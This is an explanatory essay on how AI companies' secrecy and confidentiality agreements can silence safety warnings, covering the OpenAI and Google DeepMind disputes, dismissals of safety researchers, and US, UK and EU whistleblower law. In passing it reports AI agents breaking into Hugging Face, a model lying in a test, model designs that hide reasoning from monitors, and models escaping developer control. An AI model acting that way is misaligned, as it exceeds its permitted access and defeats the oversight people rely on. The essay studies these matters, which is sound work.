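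Inventors under wartime secrecy orders could not publish their inventions and often could not sell them. An AI company sells access to its model and hides only how it works, so it still has a reason to invent, and the damage that Gross found to the companies themselves probably doesn't carry over. Secrecy could still damage other people's follow-on work, though probably for less time, since several AI companies are working on the same problems and some of them will find the hidden method themselves.

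### The case for withholding

Companies need to earn back what they spend on research, which is harder if rivals can use the results for free. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that some monopoly profit is worth tolerating because it pays for later innovation. Bostrom takes this argument seriously but doubts that investment would collapse without secrecy. Copying takes time, and a company needs to do its own research to keep up with others'. A company may also own something that an idea makes more valuable. A mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore profits from its own deposits even if others copy the technique, and an AI company with large data centres and many customers can benefit from its research in a similar way. Bostrom thinks a rule forcing every company to be more open could speed up progress or slow it down, while one company choosing to be more open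 would probably speed it up.

Other results could help people do harm, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards against helping with weapons. Nobody can take back such a result once it is published. That risk is a good reason to withhold a small part of what companies keep secret, but it does little to justify hiding how much computing a model took. It would justify much more secrecy if making AI more capable were dangerous in itself. Anthropic took roughly that view in 2023, when it said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress.

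A company that believes this can still publish its safety research. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. How much it spills over depends on the finding.

### A finding that serves both purposes

In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that worked through a problem in writing before it answered. This text, called a chain of thought, made the model better at mathematics and coding. People could also read it for signs that the model was planning something it shouldn't. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told the Wall Street Journal it was a "happy coincidence" that the text did both.

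The discovery that models do better when they write out their reasoning matters to both safety and capabilities research. A company that published it in full to help safety researchers would also show rivals how to build a stronger model. If the company kept it secret to protect its lead, outside scientists would be slower to learn how to monitor such models. The same conflict applies to the reasoning a model writes out, which safety researchers want to read and others want to use to train copycat models.

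In summer 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less of their reasoning down. Mikita Balesni, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a proposal with colleagues for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide the reasoning. He says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with an outside researcher, and sent him a version with the company's secrets removed. OpenAI later fired Balesni in a dispute over confidentiality. The general argument could be shared without the secrets, but evidence that a particular design hides a model's reasoning would be much harder to publish. Anyone checking the evidence would need to know the design, and a rival would want to know it for the extra ability.

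Findings about what a model does are usually easier to publish without revealing secrets. A company can report that its model lied in a test, or give the model's score on a test of hacking ability, without explaining how it trained the model. But explaining why the model lied may require describing the training, and another company would need that explanation to avoid the same fault.

A response to Bostrom published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, instead separates technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a company's goals, its forecasts and who sits on its ethics board. Companies could publish most of their strategic information without revealing their methods, although the forecasts would be useful to rivals.

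### The short run and the long run

Bostrom's answer depends on how far ahead he looks. In the short run, he thinks almost any increase in openness is good, because sharing existing code and ideas lets more people use them at very little cost. He expected the gain to be small because so much was already public in 2017, but it would be larger now that companies hide more.

His long-term concern is AI far more capable than people. Its designers would need to make it do what they intend, and whoever controlled it would need to use it for the common good. If every developer had the same algorithms, the leader would have less time to fix a safety problem before somebody overtook it, so he is wary of openness about code and science at that stage. But outsiders would be especially useful for finding safety problems. It's easier to fool yourself about whether your AI is safe than about whether it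 is capable, because you get more objective feedback about what it can do. That is a good argument against letting a company choose which of its safety results outsiders see.

His answer also depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want openness, because faster progress would bring those people the benefits sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding a catastrophe, even if that means slower progress.

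Bostrom considers a compromise in which a developer is open at first and closes later. Early openness would do little harm, because rivals would have learned the same things anyway by the time AI became dangerous. OpenAI's history since 2015 looks a lot like this, but it closed around the time its models became commercially useful, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have closed then for safety alone.

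He also points out that the compromise gives up one purpose of openness, which is to assure everyone else that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI. A company that can stop sharing at the crucial moment can't offer that assurance. Technology companies had given a similar assurance to academics, who joined on the promise that they could publish. After ChatGPT's release, according to Semafor, the top AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

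## When does confidentiality silence warnings about danger?

An AI company's staff are usually the first to know when it takes a dangerous risk, and nearly all of them have promised confidentiality. The promise needn't stop them from raising the alarm, but it is most likely to when it covers criticism as well as secrets, or when staff can't tell beforehand what their employer will treat as a leak. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both had public disputes over this since 2024.

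### OpenAI's exit papers

The exit papers that OpenAI used until May 2024 banned departing employees from ever criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes clauses that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". In principle, someone who published a critical blog post could have owed the company more than they owned.

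People who refused to sign risked losing vested shares, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused when he left in April 2024, although he expected to forfeit shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He told Vox he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly.

Vox reported the terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to vested shares. Business Insider recounts that Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company holding the staff's shares almost unlimited power to take them back. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives often sign documents they haven't read closely. But the power came from the holding company's own rules, not from a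 stray sentence in a form letter.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing promises, except where the promise was mutual, according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

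OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's shares, but its threat to do so worked by getting people to sign, and the company had no reason to carry it out against those who did.

The LessWrong post listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed. Partly because of the secrecy clause, only five of them had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. One former employee received an email cancelling the promise not to criticise the company, noticed that they still couldn't reveal having made it, and wrote back to ask for permission. Several people on the list worked on AI policy or safety testing, some of them for the US and British governments, so the public couldn't tell whether officials who might have to judge OpenAI were free to criticise it.

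Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and later ran the non-profit METR, didn't think fear of a penalty had ever affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements silence people more, because they already cover any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company. She also mentioned many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts, and informal pressure, such as a company becoming less keen to work with a critic or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

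If Barnes is right, dropping non-disparagement clauses solves only part of the problem. It frees former employees to comment on what the company has published, but most warnings about danger depend on things they saw at work.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

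The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but their agreements let them complain only to the company that may be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signers asked companies to accept four principles:

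- A company should not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested shares or other earned benefits.
- It should provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
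- It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request was by far the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous and would damage the trust that lets colleagues speak freely. The signers had partly anticipated this, accepting that people should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But they didn't specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. A company can't be sure that any secret is safe if its employees decide, but the right to disclose may be worthless if the company does.

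OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that staff could already use an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline meets only part of the signers' second request, because they also wanted concerns to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

A month later, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures covered by law, and that it had already changed its exit papers.

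The Republican senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman to ask how often since 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). A low number would have been hard to interpret, since staff might have had nothing to report or been afraid to ask. To show what was at stake, Grassley cited a Washington Post article in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" the safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date.

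### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

OpenAI's retreat did not make its competitors rewrite their contracts. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit that month over military work, posted the clause online the same day. It came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Kirsch said it had no exemption for legally protected disclosures and that he had formally complained about it in September without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

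Current staff in Britain then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. According to NDTV, one employee told The Washington Post that staff speaking out was often the only way the public learned of harms from AI.

On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Four days later a spokesperson said Google had changed its terms for new hires so that the ban on criticism would end when they left. The spokesperson added that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and the company said staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels. Google didn't say whether it would amend existing contracts.

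British law voids any contract term that tries to prevent a legally protected disclosure, so Google's clause probably couldn't have stopped many genuine warnings about danger. Staff still wanted the company to remove it. One of them said, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

Google may not have meant to intimidate anybody, since lawyers often copy clauses from old templates without much thought. But even an unenforceable clause can silence people. Suppose a former researcher wants to write an article criticising DeepMind. She thinks there is a 2% chance that Google would sue, and that defending herself would cost £50,000 she would never recover, even if she won. The expected cost is £1,000, for an article that earns her nothing and mostly benefits other people. She might reasonably decide not to write it, and nobody would know she had considered it.

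Google's promise reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because later management could change its mind. An English court might enforce the promise if a former employee had relied on it, but she would have to go to court to find out. Barnes had the same difficulty with OpenAI's email releasing her, because the original agreement stated that only a document signed by both sides could change it.

Liguori and Kirsch spoke publicly despite the clause, so it clearly doesn't silence everyone. Their cases can't show how many people it did silence.

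### What happened when states limited NDAs

The best evidence on how many people keep quiet comes from ordinary American workplaces. After the #MeToo movement showed that companies had used confidentiality agreements to hide sexual harassment, California and New Jersey in 2019 and Illinois in 2020 stopped employers from using such agreements to conceal unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used these laws to measure what the agreements had been hiding, based on reviews by current and former employees on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers.

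The economists compared how reviews changed in the three states with how they changed in states that had kept their rules, because opinions of employers might have been changing everywhere. They also compared industries, since about 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services had signed NDAs, against 41% in construction. If the laws worked by loosening NDAs, reviews should have changed more where NDAs were common. For example, if ratings in California fell by 0.3 stars more in NDA-heavy industries than in other industries, but by only 0.1 stars more in states without a new law, the method would attribute the 0.2-star difference to the law.

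Average ratings fell by about 5% after the laws, in an industry with typical NDA use. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (Upjohn Institute, 2026) reports that the later version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* puts the fall at about 6%, concentrated among employers that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section of the review on an employer's drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the section on its good points stayed the same length, which suggests that people had not simply become more talkative.

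Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation.

The economists couldn't check whether each review was true, but other evidence suggests that much of the new information was. Sockin and colleagues found signs that more workers complained to the federal agencies responsible for discrimination and workplace safety. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that press coverage of the affected companies increased and became more negative, and that share prices reacted more strongly to the articles, presumably because investors thought they were learning something. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after states limited NDAs, which would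 be hard to explain if employees' complaints had been unfounded.

Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the changes to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed, rather than to the laws themselves.

The evidence is strong enough to believe that broad confidentiality agreements suppress unflattering information, but the size of the effect may be quite different at an AI company. Researchers there have more money at stake than most Glassdoor reviewers, and only a few people could have written a warning about an unreleased model, so its author would be easy to identify. On the other hand, a description of a dangerous model might give away trade secrets, unlike a complaint about a bullying manager. The state laws also covered only unlawful conduct. Releasing a model after hurried testing may be legal, so a similar statute would do little for an employee who objected.

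### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The firings had nothing to do with non-disparagement. Korbak had publicly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but happy that he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI began investigating a suspected leak after The Information reported in September on the design of the Astra model. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the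 three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them, according to Hindustan Times.

Greenblatt had a legitimate reason to talk to OpenAI staff. OpenAI had let METR investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the work and communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

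In a public statement on 9 October, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

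All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI gave them no written explanation, and the oral ones differed. Korbak says the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for an earlier task, had asked the company to remove it almost a year before, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

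The researchers called the reasons a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, they urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Agreeing was easy, but the company later reported a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, the non-profit where Greenblatt had been chief scientist.

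OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether the company has found The Information's source. It isn't known whether other employees used Signal with the same outsiders and kept their jobs. Staff found the recorder behind the conference-room television the day before the dismissals. The phone inspections came earlier, so the recorder didn't start the investigation, but it may have made executives less patient with anyone they distrusted.

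### The earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner, who had written the 2023 memo warning about the company's security, said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

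Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* discusses Aschenbrenner's detailed account of his dismissal, which he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. Aschenbrenner said the document was about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, and that he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him he was being fired, rather than just warned, because of his security memo. OpenAI said publicly that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal.

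In both cases, OpenAI dismissed people who had argued for more caution and had shared something with outside safety researchers. But Aschenbrenner could describe what he was accused of sharing, so outsiders could judge whether it sounded harmful. Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they can't do this because nobody has told them what they are accused of sharing. Mowshowitz, who thinks Aschenbrenner's account is credible, suggests that OpenAI may have learned from the earlier case, since telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong made the company look worse.

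Companies have a perverse incentive to make vague accusations, because everybody can see when a precise accusation is weak, whereas a vague one is much harder to disprove.

### Why a warning can look like a leak

A security team investigating a leak sees much the same evidence whether an employee has been helping a rival or warning a safety group. In both cases the employee has read about a secret project, contacted someone outside the company and perhaps used a private phone. Both also have reason to delete messages, since an employee who warned a safety group may fear retaliation.

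Disappearing messages are therefore weak evidence alone. Suppose five of a company's 4,500 employees are passing secrets to rivals, and four of those five use disappearing messages. If 30% of the other employees use them too, that is about 1,350 innocent people. An employee who uses them has about a 0.3% chance of being a leaker, compared with 0.1% for an employee picked at random. But if other evidence, such as a record of who opened a certain document, had already put one employee's chance at one in four, using disappearing messages would raise it to nearly one in two. Korbak says they are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If he is right, the case against the three depends almost entirely on evidence that OpenAI hasn't described.

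Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent person. An investigator who finds an empty chat can't tell whether it contained a training method or lunch plans.

Sometimes a message is both a warning and a leak, as when an employee tells a safety group that a particular new design hides a model's reasoning. Even a trustworthy recipient could repeat the information to colleagues or have their phone hacked. A spy could also pose as a worried safety researcher, since a conscientious employee might tell such a person things they would never tell a competitor.

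OpenAI therefore had a legitimate interest in which channels its staff used, even to talk to people it had invited in. But a company that investigates its own staff has a reason to err towards dismissal. It bears much of the loss if it keeps someone who is leaking secrets, whereas if it dismisses someone who was only trying to warn people, it loses a good researcher but most of the harm from the missed warning may fall on the public.

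Clear rules would make the evidence easier to interpret. If a company provides an approved, confidential way to speak to outside safety groups, an employee who avoids it looks more suspicious. Without such a channel, using Signal might mean only that the employee wanted to work quickly. The three researchers asked for written rules so that nobody would have to guess the limits, and a company worried about spies should want them too.

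### How to tell a pretext from a breach

The most informative evidence would be what the employee sent, if it survives. Someone who wants to warn people has a reason to remove details that a competitor could use, as Balesni says he did with his proposal, whereas someone helping a competitor would leave them in. If OpenAI has a copy of a message containing an unpublished training method, that would do much to justify a dismissal. The published report might also contain a detail that appeared only in one person's copy of a document, which would point to that person or someone they had shared it with.

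Investigators should also check how the company treated other employees who broke the same rule. If ten employees discussed the Hugging Face investigation with METR on Signal and OpenAI fired only the one who criticised it in public, the rule about Signal would look like an excuse. If it fired or disciplined all ten, the rule would look genuine, though perhaps too strict. Only the company has this information, but it could share the records with an independent reviewer without naming anyone publicly.

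The timing is less conclusive here. OpenAI opened its investigation after a news report that appeared to contain company secrets, which is an ordinary reason to look for a leak. A company that only wanted to remove three critics wouldn't have needed to wait for such a report. But a real leak can also give managers an opportunity to remove people they already disliked, and the three had been prominent critics for months.

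Punishment for a real breach can still be retaliation. Aschenbrenner did share a document, but by his account he would have received only a warning if he hadn't complained about security. Whether he was retaliated against depends on how the company would have treated a well-liked employee who broke the same rule but had never complained. Outsiders often argue instead about whether any rule was broken.

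OpenAI could protect its secrets and still give the researchers a specific written accusation, because they already know whatever they are supposed to have leaked. It might have to hide how it detected the leak, since that could help the next person avoid detection. An outside lawyer reporting to the board could examine the detection methods, hear both sides and publish a conclusion without the technical details. The company would have to accept the risk that the lawyer would find against it.

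From what is public, it seems fairly likely that at least Korbak broke a rule, because he acknowledges using Signal and OpenAI says it wasn't approved. There is no public evidence that any of the three gave a secret to a reporter or a rival. Their different explanations, and the company's refusal to put anything in writing, make a pretext more plausible. So does OpenAI's earlier treatment of employees who left, though that is weaker evidence about what happened in 2026. But Balesni said part of him hoped the dismissals were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

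Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff on this. But the dismissals probably frightened some staff, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure they aren't doing the same thing, and the easiest way to be safe is to stop talking to outsiders.

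## What may employees disclose despite a confidentiality agreement?

American, British and EU law override confidentiality agreements when an employee reports certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure. The exceptions are narrower than many employees probably assume. Most cover only law-breaking, and a company can build a very dangerous AI model without breaking any law. In the United States, hardly any protect an employee who talks to a journalist or an outside safety group.

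### Exceptions in US federal law

In 2016, Congress added an exception to trade-secret law. Section 1833(b) of the US Code's *Economic espionage* chapter protects people from liability under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The older rule required the official's agency to have authority over the violation, and a worried engineer might not know whether it did.

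The immunity blocks trade-secret claims but doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract, although a judge would probably be reluctant to let a company use the contract to punish a disclosure that Congress has excused. The immunity doesn't stop the company from dismissing the person, and it doesn't excuse someone who breaks into a system to collect evidence.

Employers must explain the immunity in any contract that covers secrets, or refer in the contract to a policy that describes how to report violations. A company that does neither can still sue an employee, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages for wilful theft. If Alder, the invented company with the training recipe, had given no notice and sued the engineer who took the recipe, the most it could win in damages would fall from $90 million to $30 million.

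Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the financial regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from talking to the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule also applies to private companies, and the SEC has used it against at least one. According to the law firm Hinshaw's *SEC Charges More Public Companies for Confidentiality Agreements That Might Deter Whistleblowers*, employers have settled such cases by amending their agreements and paying a civil penalty. An employee fired for reporting to the SEC has a separate claim for reinstatement and double back pay. Whistleblowers can also receive 10–30% of what the SEC collects in a large case.

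For someone worried about an AI model, this helps only if the company has misled investors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. A company that told investors it had thoroughly tested a model when it hadn't would be making a similar false statement. A company that had said nothing about testing would be much harder to accuse.

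Labour law is the only federal exception here that can protect a conversation with a journalist. The National Labor Relations Act protects private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union, and that can include taking their complaint to the press. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and therefore many of the senior people who know most. Employees have six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay but can't fine the employer.

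The Act probably protects engineers who jointly complain that managers gave them a week to do a month of safety tests, because the complaint is about their workload. It probably doesn't protect them if they say that the model could kill people, because that is about a danger to the public. They can't reveal trade secrets in either complaint.

### Dangers that break no law

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single whistleblower law. One federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. An official who tests a model for the US government could therefore have more protection when warning about it than the engineer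 who built it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk in advance and told a government body, because no break-in had yet occurred and no statute obviously prohibited running the test.

A rule that allows employees to disclose dangers is vaguer than one that allows them to disclose law-breaking, since people can reasonably disagree about how dangerous a model is. But courts have applied the "substantial and specific" danger test to government employees for decades, and an employee who has to find a broken law before disclosing a danger may spend months looking for one.

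### California's SB 53

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It bars AI developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

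Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model, so it applies to unreleased models.

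*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the think tank LawAI, criticises the threshold because it interprets the law as not covering a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. It also interprets the definition as excluding a cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out, however large. That would be a strange omission, since spies want to steal these models and a thief would probably give the stolen model instructions.

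SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition "unprecedented" and a high bar. LawAI thinks it probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, and arguably anyone in information security, but a court may have to decide. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any legal violation, including a breach of SB 53. Any employee could therefore report that a large developer had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Neither law covers contractors or the outside organisations that test models.

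An employee might not know whether SB 53 applies to her company. The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet this threshold. More companies have probably met it since, but many of them keep secret how much computing they use.

SB 53's most useful remedy is its rule on proof. The employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Outsiders couldn't settle that question for the dismissals at OpenAI because the company had the records. In court, a company that withheld its records would probably lose. The employee can also ask for a quick order protecting her during the case, and the judge must consider whether refusing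 it would frighten other employees out of reporting. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, which is small for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

Developers with more revenue than that must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify who wrote a report, and that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying.

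A protected report may still achieve nothing. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when the company has broken no law.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 limits confidentiality clauses like Google DeepMind's. IBTimes UK explains that the disclosures it protects can concern dangers to health and safety as well as crimes and legal breaches. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show the danger, which need only affect one person, and that revealing it is in the public interest. A worker dismissed for a protected disclosure can claim compensation with no upper limit.

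The danger must, however, have happened already or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in a neighbouring part of the same section as "more probable than not". If the same reading applies here, a 5% chance that a model will kill thousands of people might not count. An employee would argue that a 5% chance already puts people in danger, and she might be right, but she would risk her job by relying on that argument.

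The law also makes it easiest to justify telling the employer or a lawyer, and next easiest to justify telling a regulator on an official list, if the matter falls within that regulator's responsibilities. Britain has no general AI regulator, so an engineer might have to persuade a body responsible for workplace safety or data protection that a language model is its concern. Employees may tell anyone else, including a journalist, under stricter conditions.

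The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wider group of people, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers can report to the company or directly to a public authority. They can be mistaken, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach of EU law. They aren't liable for revealing a secret if they reasonably thought this was necessary to reveal the breach, and a contract can't take this right away. An employer that punishes them has to prove that it acted for another reason.

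Since 2 August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, but until August 2026 people who used it to report a breach of the Act had to rely on whatever other protection their country offered.

The directive covers breaches of the law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, but not dangers that involve no breach. This seriously limits its protection for reports about unreleased models, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Member states can go further, and France, where the AI company Mistral is based, also protects reports of a threat to the public interest.

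### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill, would bring something like the British approach to the whole United States. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reported a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. They could report to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to deal with the problem.

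The bill would also protect warnings about security lapses that could let someone, "including a foreign entity", steal advanced AI. Such warnings help protect against espionage. The bill is meant to cover reports like Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo warning about OpenAI's security. SB 53, by contrast, counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or loss.

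An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take her case to a jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. She could win her job back, double back pay, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The company could not use a contract to take away these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

The value of the bill's double back pay to an employee at an AI company would depend largely on whether it covers shares. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year in salary and $1.6 million in vesting shares, and wins her case after a year without work. If back pay means only salary, she would get $800,000, less than half of what she lost. If it includes the shares, she would get $4 million. The bill doesn't define back pay, although a court could also compensate her separately for the shares.

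Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The next month too few senators voted to start debating the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

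Grassley tried again in late September by asking for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and it isn't clear whether the final version will include the amendment. If it doesn't, and Grassley's bill doesn't pass separately, his bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors would then have to start again, under Democratic majorities in both chambers.

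Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken employees' existing protection. It would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of its authors is reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict. Whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive depends on the final wording.

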